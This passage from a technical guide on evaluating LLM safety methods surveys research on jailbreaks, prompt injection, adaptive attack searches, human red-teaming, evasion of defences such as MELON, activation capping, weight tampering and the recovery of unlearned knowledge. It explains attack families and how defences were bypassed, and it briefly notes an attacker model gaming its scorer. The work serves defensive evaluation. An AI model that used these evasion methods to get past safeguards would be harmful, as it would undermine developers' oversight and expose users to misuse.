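In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied how much robustness o1-preview and o1-mini gained from more inference-time compute. Both are early reasoning models, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. The team did not adversarially train the models for the tasks. In one group of tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker wrote that text to try to make the model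 answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7.

One static attack filled the space with many examples of the answer the attacker wanted. For any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. Sometimes the rate rose first, which the team attributes to the model needing some reasoning to follow the attacker's instruction at all. More reasoning also helped against an adaptive attacker, a language model that learned from its failures over up to 25 attempts.

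These tasks are unambiguous, since anyone can check whether the model answered 42. For harmful requests, the static claim held for these models but the adaptive claim did not. The team combined 60 harmful requests with 35 published jailbreaks and scored each request by the worst tenth of the model's responses. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But when the adaptive attacker could rewrite the requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

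Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to the scoring. The attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked for general information that had both good and bad uses. The judge compared the answer with the original harmful request and counted the attack as a success even if the answer broke none of OpenAI's rules. Their explanation is plausible, but the result is still hard to interpret because the same score could come from a harmless answer or from a real loophole in the rules.

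The team also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers kept going until they had 20 successful prompts at each level. More reasoning made attacks harder but didn't stop them. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between.

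An attacker may also be able to influence how long the model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made attacks on it more successful. Unusually long reasoning may also be a bad sign, since at all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Fortune (2025) reports that a later attack, which fills the model's reasoning with harmless material, succeeded 27% of the time with minimal reasoning and at least 80% of the time with very long reasoning. A claim about reasoning time should therefore specify whether the developer or the attacker controls it.

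White-box access weakened the result too. Zaremba and colleagues optimised the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model, which an ordinary user can't enter directly. More reasoning usually helped against this attack, but with enough vectors the attack remained quite effective at the levels of reasoning they tested. They appropriately claim only that extra reasoning improves robustness in a variety of settings, "not that these particular models are unbreakable".

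### When the attacker can read the reasoning

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 models from users, but many open models show theirs. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with reasoning limits between 100 and 16,000 tokens. They scored the final answers first, then the reasoning text by itself, to account for an attacker who could read it. The table gives the change in resistance from the lowest limit to the highest.

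| Test | Final answers | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | About 35% to 75% (QwQ-32B) | About 90% to below 20% (R1-Qwen-14B) |
| Extraction of a secret from the prompt | About 60% to 80% (QwQ-32B) | Down by roughly 60% (R1-Qwen-14B) |
| Harmful requests | Steady at about 70% (Qwen3-8B) | Down by 20% to 40% (several models) |

The gains in the middle column seem to depend on the model having a clear rule to reason about. In the injection test, the prompt included a rule against following instructions in the data, and Wu, Xiang and colleagues think longer reasoning helped the model identify and apply that rule.

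Their explanation for the losses is a matter of probability. If every token of reasoning has at least a chance $p$ of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, then

$$\Pr[\text{something harmful within } L \text{ tokens}]\ \ge\ 1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, the chance of a leak is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. The assumption that $p$ never reaches zero is weak, since a model that decides early on to protect a secret might never mention it again. Even without this assumption, the total risk can only stay the same or grow as the text gets longer, because more text can't remove a leak that has already happened.

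How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker can read the reasoning, secrets and dangerous instructions are exposed as soon as they appear there. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants the model to act, so a model that works through the injected instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it has resisted the attack. The fall in the prompt injection test, the largest in the table, is therefore the least worrying, as Wu, Xiang and colleagues recognise. They also used no attacks designed to exploit visible reasoning, so they may have underestimated the danger in the other two tests.

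A later experiment suggests that seeing a model's reasoning could help an attacker with prompt injection after all, by letting the attacker imitate its style. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports success rates of up to 50% for injections written in the target model's reasoning style, while similar standard injections never succeeded. The access statement should therefore record whether the attacker has seen the model reason, even when the attacker only wants to change what the model does.

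Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the problem entirely. Some models can use tools while they reason, and a harmful tool call takes effect whether or not anyone sees the text around it. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues simulated such calls, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The model had no real tools, so this is preliminary evidence. Wu, Xiang and colleagues also cite a public competition in which people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

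### Whether the input resembles the training data

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Extra reasoning can help a model apply a rule such as "ignore the text in the image", but only if the model can still follow instructions about that image. If the attack has distorted the image too much for that, longer reasoning helps little.

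The test used white-box attacks that changed an image step by step until the model gave the attacker's answer. The three models differed in how much they had already been trained on attacked images. To add computation, the researchers put an instruction countering the attack into the prompt and then repeated it. With large distortions, attacks on the model with the most of this training took an average of 25 steps to succeed without the instruction and 63 with five copies of it. For the model with none of this training, the number rose from 6 steps to 7. With smaller distortions, the number for a model with a little of this training rose from 19 to 27.

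This fits the hypothesis, but a single copy of the instruction had already taken the most heavily trained model to 51 steps, so most of its gain came from having the instruction at all.

The team also had the models reason step by step about 200 images altered to fool other systems. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model without the special training and from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one. Only the second gain was significant at the 1% level the team had chosen. But the gains differ by only three percentage points, or six images, so this comparison only weakly supports the idea that training made reasoning more useful.

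McDonald and colleagues worked with images, mostly on fairly small models, and it isn't clear how well the hypothesis carries over to text jailbreaks. Still, the hypothesis gives evaluators a reason to try attacks that don't look like ordinary prompts before concluding that extra reasoning helps in general. They should also compare models at the same reasoning setting, because a safety method's effect may depend on how much the model reasons.

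### Reasoning time in current models

Yin and colleagues provide a more recent measurement, on GPT-5.6-Terra. Their black-box attacker used prompt injections while the model carried out tasks such as shopping or managing code. The table gives success rates over 560 test cases.

| Reasoning effort | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
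| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

More reasoning helped a little at most. With 560 cases, each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so even the difference between low and high effort could be largely chance. The team also trained the attacker only at medium effort. An attacker trained against the high setting might do better there, which could eliminate the small gain. The effect was much smaller than the fall towards zero in o1's mathematics tasks, although the tasks and attacks also differed.

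Extra reasoning can still make a large difference when the model's main difficulty is noticing the harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes tests in which a harmful goal was spread over a long text and the model had to piece it together. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, responded safely in 7% of cases at the lowest reasoning effort, 60% at the next level and 76% at the highest. Its rate of failing to recognise the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. These were misuse requests, the kind for which o1's results had been mixed, so the earlier division between unambiguous tasks and harmful requests was probably too simple.

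Reasoning seems to help much less if the attacker has already tampered with the training data. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack that planted advertisements in a model's answers succeeded about 80% of the time, however long the model reasoned. Another attack, which planted a false idea, became less successful as the reasoning limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but the flawed reasoning returned at 4,096 and above. The model had learned the attacker's material during training, so longer reasoning gave it more room both to use that material and to correct it. A developer who trains on text from the open web can't assume that attackers can reach only the prompt.

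## Choosing the attacks

Once the evaluator has fixed the claim and the attacker's access, they look for attacks that could prove the claim wrong. It makes sense to start with the cheapest. If old jailbreak prompts work as well after training as they did before, there is probably no gain to report, and the team can avoid paying for further attacks. If the old prompts fail more often, the evaluator moves on to an automated search, then to attacks that exploit knowledge of the method, and finally to human testers.

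### Static prompts from several families

A *family* is a group of attacks that work for the same reason. A safety method may disrupt one family but not the others, so thirty prompts from a single family can amount to one test repeated thirty times. The first six families in the table follow the taxonomy in *AI Security Leaderboard*. The last column contains guesses for the evaluator to start from.

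| Family | Why it can work | A method that might affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and fiction | The model answers as a character who would comply | Anything that stabilises the model's usual persona |
| False authority | The prompt imitates a policy or a higher-ranked instruction | Instruction-priority training |
| Completing a document or program | The harmful content appears as a gap to fill | Training that judges the answer and ignores how the request looks |
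| Disguise, such as codes, translation or text in images | The request takes a form that safety training rarely covered | Training on many rewordings of the same request |
| Planted examples | Invented earlier turns show the model complying | Training that makes answers depend less on earlier turns |
| Follow-up pressure | Later messages ask for more detail or argue with the model's hesitation | Training against flattery |
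| Optimised strings | An algorithm has found text that shifts the output of one particular model | Any fine-tuning at all |

The last row is suspect because an optimised string is fitted to one set of weights, and any further training changes those weights. If a method reduces the success of old optimised strings but not of other attacks, the most likely explanation is that the strings no longer fit the model.

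Prompts copied word for word from the internet also go out of date, because developers block the ones that circulate widely. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, therefore rebuilt the techniques behind public jailbreaks as 67 parts that combine into more than 100 million prompts. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had assembled. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

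The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks against xAI's Grok 4.5, and the expert ones included 385. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. The two approaches' success rates rose and fell together across models and areas, so the experts mostly sharpened attacks on weak points that random sampling had already exposed. Random sampling is thus a reasonable way to find a model's weak points, but it badly understates how weak the model is. It is also cheap, costing about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

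An attack set that covers too few areas can make a new model look more improved than it is. Expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on the newer Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. An evaluator who had tested only biology would have reported a large improvement.

Static sets also leave an evaluator little to measure on the strongest models, because a safety method can hardly improve a score that is already close to perfect. Neither the random nor the expert combinations included a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The set also excluded every attack that adapts to the model's replies.

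### Attacks that training did not contain

The evaluator should test a retargeted method on attack families outside its training data, which requires setting aside at least one whole family before training begins.

An attack can be new in several ways, and Guo and colleagues tested more than one of them. They first kept the tasks from training and changed the attacks. The new attacks either contained a fake system message, came from a language model trained to write them, or came from an earlier campaign with human testers. Their instruction-priority training helped against all three. They then changed the tasks as well. The share of correct responses rose from 84% to 95% in conversations where the user contradicted the system message, but stayed at 86% where the application's developer did.

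The measured improvement in resistance to prompt injection depended heavily on the test. On OpenAI's internal set of static injections, resistance rose from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose from 88% to 91%. These results don't contradict each other, because the second test had much less room for improvement. But a paper that reported only one of them would suggest that training had either solved the problem or barely helped.

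### Automated search

A static prompt can't react to a refusal, but a search can. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop that most automated attacks share:

1. *Propose.* Write some candidate prompts.
2. *Score.* Send them to the model and rate how close each one came to success.
3. *Select.* Keep the most promising.
4. *Update.* Use those to change how the next candidates are written, then start again.

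If the search scores attacks only as successes or failures, the early candidates all get zero and the search has no basis for choosing which ones to build on. The team's search therefore used a second language model to rate each attempt from 1 to 10, and passed the tested model's reply back to the program that wrote the next candidates. With finer scores, however, an attacker model can learn to raise its score without achieving anything. In one test, it learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo the phrase but revealed nothing about the defence. The team therefore checked every successful attack by hand.

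In October 2025, they reported results for four kinds of attacker, each of which runs the loop differently:

- A *gradient* attack needs white-box access. The team considers current versions unreliable for text and used one on only a single defence.
- A *search* attack has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, while a program stores the best and most varied ones. It had up to 800 queries for each scenario.
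- A *reinforcement learning* attack trains the attacker model itself, so that it gets better at writing attacks. It ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample.
- *Human* attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

The team attacked 12 published defences of four types: protective prompts, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Against each defence, the team used only the attackers it thought most likely to succeed, never all four. Success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

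The table covers seven of the defences on two models, with prompt injections in 80 scenarios. The static attack is the standard one from the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
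| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios. An evaluator who used only the static attack would have concluded that the model had no weakness to fix. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON looked perfect against the static attack.

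Results for the other five defences were similar. The attackers succeeded at least 96% of the time against four of them. Against the fifth, Data Sentinel, they got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with an accuracy above 80%, about the same as with no defence.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that protective prompts add no robustness. The results for GPT-5 Mini don't quite fit this, since Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. The team expects that a search with more queries would also break GPT-5 Mini, which seems likely given how the other models fared. The gap still matters when evaluating a safety method's effect on a model, because making attacks require more queries is itself an effect. An evaluator can measure it by running several searches per request and reporting the success rate at several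 query limits, such as 50, 200 and 800.

Many teams can run such a search, but 80 scenarios at up to 800 queries each can take 64,000 queries for one model, and a comparison needs the same for both the base model and the benign control. In practice fewer queries are usually enough, because the search rarely improved after its first 100 to 200.

The defences that failed depend on a model or a filter recognising an attack, so the results also don't show that every possible defence fails. The team left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because an injection couldn't succeed against them in most of these scenarios.

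A search that finds no successful attack is weak evidence that none exists, as the attacks on GPT-5.6-Terra showed. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained attackers in three ways and found that one way often worked on targets where the other two had almost entirely failed.

### What "adaptive" means for a method that isn't a defence

A search that learns from the model's replies is already adaptive, but it can succeed more often if it is also given details of the safety method. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, a search without these details succeeded 76% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search full details of MELON, it found injections that took effect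 only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

With a defence like MELON, the attacker knows what to work around, because the designers explained how it is supposed to stop attacks. Nobody has written such an explanation for a method that was built to reduce flattery. The evaluator has to supply one by stating how the method *could* be blocking attacks, and can then choose three groups of attacks to test that explanation:

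- attacks that this mechanism should stop;
- attacks that avoid the mechanism;
- attacks optimised against the changed model, by a search or a person who knows about the method.

If published jailbreaks succeed less often after anti-flattery training, this may be because the model has become less likely to change its answer to please the user. In that case, the training should weaken attacks that rely on insistence, emotional appeals or claims about what the user believes. It should not affect a request in code or an instruction hidden in a web page, because neither depends on the model's tendency to please the user.

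If only the attacks based on social pressure succeed less often, the explanation looks right, and the team should limit its claim to those attacks. If success falls just as much for requests in code, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, and the evaluator should suspect that the model now refuses more of everything. The optimised attacks show whether social pressure works again once the attacker has looked for wording the new model still accepts. The evaluator should write down these predictions in advance, like the list of risks.

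### Human testers

People find attacks that programs miss. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, which had $20,000 in prizes, people and the automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario independently and the search had only one run. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So the search was about as good as a strong individual, and the advantage of human testing came largely from having many people.

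The participants didn't know whether they faced a defence, or which one, so the test could have been harder. The team recommends telling testers how the defence works. It also recommends that researchers spend some time trying to break their own method, because they often know best where it is weak. This costs almost nothing, so a team that can't afford a competition has no good reason to skip it.

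Paid testers need a reason to keep working on a hard target. Guo and colleagues assigned each tester a set of pairings, each a model and a type of task. Every pairing had a bounty of $30 per assigned tester, split among those who succeeded. Most pairings had 17 testers, so the bounty was usually $510. A tester who was the only one to succeed on a difficult pairing received the whole bounty, so testers had little reason to share a working attack with the others.

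Human tests are slow to repeat on every new version of a model, and their success rates are hard to compare. In the competition, a higher share of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting than without it on four of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% succeeded with the defence and 28.8% without. This is probably because different people sent different numbers of submissions and some kept resubmitting prompts that worked, not because Spotlighting helped the attackers. Evaluators comparing two models should assign testers at random, give each the same number of attempts, and explain the safety method without revealing which model has it.

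### Instruction labels inside a model

*Instructional Segment Embedding*, from October 2024, is a good case for these steps because its results on static and adaptive jailbreaks are so different. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Wu and colleagues added a second learned list that records where the token came from. For token $x_m$ from source $h_m$, the model receives

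$$e_m = E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m],$$

where $h_m$ is 0 for the system message, 1 for the user, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. Every word thus carries a label with its rank. The primary goal was to make the model respect that ranking.

The training data contained no jailbreaks. The team tested the models on 313 harmful requests, each combined with a jailbreak chosen at random from public collections. The labels improved resistance with two of the three training sets and made little difference with the third. With the plainest training set, resistance improved in all six categories of harm, by up to 18%. This improvement is hard to explain by a general increase in refusals, because the same model also complied with about 10% more harmless requests than the version without labels.

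The team also ran adaptive jailbreaks on 50 requests. The table shows how often the models responded safely.

| Training data | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 2% | 2% |
| Conversations with specific system messages | 0% | 2% |
| Conversations with conflicting instructions | 2% | 4% |

The best model resisted two of the 50 attacks, and the largest difference the labels made was one request, or two percentage points. The claim about static attacks holds, but the one about adaptive attacks does not. Wu and colleagues say they never expected the method to help against adaptive jailbreaks.

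This result is unsurprising given how the method works. A jailbreak comes from the user and is correctly labeled as the user's text, so the label gives the model no reason to distrust it. In a prompt injection, the malicious instruction is in outside data, which is labeled as text the model shouldn't obey. If this explanation is right, the gain should last longer against adaptive prompt injection than against adaptive jailbreaks.

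The team's results support this. They used GPT-4o to rewrite injections repeatedly until the model printed a particular word. The labels raised resistance from 39.9% to 57.2%, from 13.5% to 34.6%, and from 65.4% to 69.7% with the three training sets. The evidence is limited because printing one word is a much simpler goal than getting an assistant to leak a file, and the team did not try to exploit the labels in the attack.

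Another of their experiments suggests how an attacker might do that. When the team gave outside data the user's label, the model trained on conflicting instructions resisted a simple injection 76.9% of the time, down from 87.0%. The same training without any labels reached 83.7%. An attacker could create this situation by getting a user to paste a malicious document into the chat, so pasted documents belong in the attack set as a way around the mechanism.

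The attacks in the jailbreak test succeeded on nearly every request for both models, so the test can't show whether the labels made attacks slower or more expensive. An evaluator should include an attack budget at which only some attacks on the base model succeed, perhaps half, because a difference is easiest to see there.

### Newer results on instruction priority

Guo and colleagues reported a stronger result in 2026, probably in part because of how they trained the model. Nasr and colleagues had tested three defences that trained on attacks prepared in advance, and broke each at least 96% of the time. They point out that the same approach had failed for image classifiers, where meaningful robustness came only from optimising new attacks during training. The OpenAI team did something similar for GPT-5 Mini, using an attacker that revised its prompts against the current version of the model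 throughout training.

The improvement survived adaptive human testers, but they attacked the same types of task that the model had trained on, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a banned word. None of them tried to get help with a crime. The result is good evidence that the improvement in instruction priority, which was the primary goal, holds up against adaptive attacks.

The evidence for the secondary properties is weaker. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, but this was measured on a fixed set of difficult conversations. The prompt injection tests were also static, so the published results for jailbreaks and prompt injection support only claims about fixed tests. The paper's introduction reports the safety and prompt injection results in the same paragraph as the human testing, so a reader could easily assume that the human testing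 covers them too.

The team also trained an attacker against the finished model. Its success rate started low and climbed gradually, with no sign of a fixed limit. Adding a second model to check each response slowed the attacker considerably. In the static tests, extra safeguards like this one had helped the newly trained model little, and some had made it less robust. A developer relying only on static tests could therefore have removed a safeguard that helps against attackers who adapt.

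### A limit on the model's persona

For activation capping, the published attacks closely match the method's mechanism. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) proposes the method to stop models from drifting out of their usual character in long conversations. For example, a model talking with a distressed user may begin to present itself as the user's only friend.

The team recorded a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes text, as it played 275 roles such as a pirate or a consultant. They subtracted the average for these roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. The difference is a direction, $v$, that runs from "playing a character" towards "being the assistant". If $h$ is the model's activation at some layer, the cap changes it to

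$$h - v\cdot\min\left(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\ 0\right),$$

where $\langle h,v\rangle$ measures how far $h$ lies along $v$, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. If the model is already above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it has drifted below, the formula adds enough of $v$ to bring it back to $\tau$ (this assumes that $v$ has length 1).

The main test used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system message that gives the model a character likely to answer it. Without the cap, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time on three open models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question alone. The cap reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on the two models that received it, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without a noticeable loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. From these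 starting rates, a 60% reduction would still leave about a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks working.

Lu and colleagues tried four values of $\tau$ and many ranges of layers, and chose the combination that best reduced these jailbreaks while preserving the model's abilities. That is a sensible way to build a safeguard, but it makes jailbreak resistance a target, so the gain isn't strictly incidental. The 60% figure may also be slightly too optimistic, since the best of many settings usually does a little worse on new data.

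Every jailbreak in this test relied on giving the model a character. The figures therefore don't measure resistance to disguised requests, document completion, planted examples, optimised strings, prompt injection or an attacker who knows about the cap.

Under the formula, the cap does nothing while the model stays above $\tau$, and the team found that technical questions and practical how-to requests tend to keep it there. An attacker could therefore try to present a harmful request as ordinary work. This might be difficult, because in another of the team's tests, models close to the assistant end of the scale very rarely gave harmful answers. But the prompts in that test weren't designed to exploit the cap.

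A model can apparently return to its usual persona and still comply with a harmful request. In one of the team's own conversations, Qwen, running without the cap, played a broker who helps with insider trading. After the user asked a few ordinary questions about investing, Qwen's activations returned to the normal range for the assistant. When the user then asked for help with a fake passport, Qwen refused in only half of the repeated runs.

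Prompt injection exposes a more basic gap in the method. Injected instructions are often ordinary requests, so there is no obvious reason why holding a model closer to its assistant persona would stop it from following them, and it might even make the model more willing to comply.

An attack set for activation capping would therefore start with new persona jailbreaks that were not used to choose the settings. It would also include static prompts from the other families, and prompt injections. The last part would use knowledge of the cap to search for harmful requests that read like routine tasks. If the attacker can read the model's activations, the search can also reward prompts that keep the model above $\tau$.

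### A minimum set for each claim

The table gives a minimum for each of the four claims. The quantities are suggestions, and each minimum includes the attacks in the rows above it.

| Claim | Minimum attack set | Models to attack |
|---|---|---|
| No measured regression | Harmful requests without a jailbreak, plus static prompts from at least four families, including one that the method has no obvious reason to affect | Before and after training |
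| Fewer static successes | Static prompts from every family that fits the threat model, rebuilt from public techniques as well as copied. At least one family that played no part in training or tuning. Attacks that the supposed mechanism should stop, and attacks that avoid it | The same two, plus the benign control |
| Fewer adaptive successes | A general search with several runs per request and results at several budgets. A second search that knows how the method works. A few days of attempts by the method's own developers. Evidence that each search succeeds against a comparable model | The same three, with a new search for each |
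| Fit to be relied on | Outside testers who know the method and get paid for successes. Prompt injection if the system reads outside material. Attacks on the weights if an attacker could obtain them. A new search after every release | The complete system, with its safeguards on and then off |

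## Testing against attackers who can change the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing, without needing a jailbreak, and the developer can't watch or filter what they do. The most obvious case is when a developer publishes the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) lists two others: services that let customers fine-tune a model, and weights that leak. A customer may also remove a safeguard by accident, because training on harmless data can undo it.

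A team that claims its anti-flattery training made an open model safer should check whether the gain persists after further training. Few developers seem to run such tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that the leading open-weight developers rigorously evaluate their models after removing the safeguards.

The tests are also useful for closed models. *Model Tampering Attacks* found that the success of some attacks on weights and activations correlates with the success of prompt attacks the evaluator has not tried. But these tests can't replace prompt attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) studied defences meant to stop harmful fine-tuning. Well-known attacks that involved no fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

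### Refusing, hiding and not knowing

A model that gives no useful answer to a question about a dangerous virus may contain the answer but refuse to give it, contain it in a form that ordinary prompts don't reach, or not contain it. Evaluators can try to tell these cases apart with prompts, further training and *probes*, which are tools meant to read an answer from the model's activations. The table shows what to expect from each.

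| Test | The model refuses | The model hides the knowledge | The model lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and reworded questions | Answers appear | Answers may appear, often only with an adaptive attack | No better than guessing |
| Brief training on unrelated text | Answers often return | Answers often return | No change |
| Training on some facts, then testing on others | Other facts return | Other facts usually return | Other facts stay missing |
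| Probes | Often find the answer | May find nothing | Find nothing |

Two kinds of method are meant to achieve what the last column describes. *Unlearning* trains an existing model to lose chosen knowledge. *Data filtering* removes text containing that knowledge before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of documents. Both are mainly meant to limit what the model knows, and resistance to jailbreaks or retraining is a further claim.

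### Unlearning and the 2024 re-evaluations

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether unlearning differs from ordinary refusal training once an attacker has the weights. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open model. One was trained with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. Another was trained with NPO, the forgetting method that Meng and colleagues also tested. The third was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to refuse questions on the same topics.

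The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-choice biology questions used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores about 25%. The team scored the option to which the model gave the highest probability, so that a written refusal would not hide the answer.

| Test | No protection | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
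| Probe (best layer) | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised text before the question | – | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing a direction from the activations | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Training on ten examples from outside the hazardous topics | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

In the first row, the model that had only learned to refuse scores lowest of the three, so a low score on ordinary questions can't show that knowledge is gone.

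The last row is the strongest evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, because ten examples from outside the hazardous topics can't have taught it the answers to hundreds of questions on those topics. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully.

The probe, called the logit lens, would have misled an evaluator who relied on it, because it found almost nothing in the RMU model, the one that recovered most completely after training. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to its earlier layers, so it can find only what the activations already express. RMU disrupts those activations, but the weights can still contain the knowledge.

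NPO resisted the attacks best, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign that it removes knowledge more deeply. But it also lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. Some of the knowledge that the attacks failed to recover from the NPO model may have been lost to general damage.

#### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

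Training on the forgotten material itself raises a difficulty: the attack may teach the facts again instead of uncovering them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to avoid this. They start from a strict definition of removal. If $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, then the information is gone only if

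$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should look no different from those it would have had if the correct year were 1949.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it as follows:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
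2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into a training set $T$ and a test set $V$.
4. Retrain the model on $T$ and test it on $V$.

Since $T$ says nothing about $V$, any fact in $V$ that comes back must have been in the weights all along. The score is

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining on }T}.$$

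The experiment used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% with each of three unlearning methods, when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

The recovery rate is easy to misread because random guessing also gets some answers right. If the original model scores 75%, a model that guesses at random still has a recovery rate of about 33%, and a rate of 88% means that the model regained about 82% of the original's advantage over guessing. The conclusion still holds after this correction, but evaluators should also report the raw accuracies.

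To check that $T$ didn't reveal $V$, Deeb and Roger invented people and birthdays that a model had never seen, then retrained it on the birthdays in $T$. Its best accuracy on the birthdays in $V$ was 31.2%. The excess over the 25% expected from guessing probably comes from reporting the best of many runs on a small test.

They also taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. This time, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, roughly what guessing would produce. An evaluator who plants facts by fine-tuning and then tests their removal may therefore overestimate how well a method works on knowledge from pretraining.

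A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts are gone, because a method might hide each fact separately, so that uncovering some doesn't uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger built a model that hid particular birthdays while still giving others. Retraining did raise its accuracy from 35% to 83%, but that was one artificial case. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with others.

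#### Results since then

Newer work has mostly confirmed these findings. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) repeats the conclusion that existing methods mainly obscure knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still treats quick recovery as an unsolved problem and uses Deeb and Roger's split to measure it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Defences that developers add after pretraining largely failed when the attacker could search for good training settings.

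Methods built to resist retraining have done little better. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one called TAR and described it as the first to withstand rigorous attacks of this kind. A year later, another team left TAR out of the defences it compared with its own, partly because two other groups had found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's general abilities.

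### Keeping the knowledge out of pretraining

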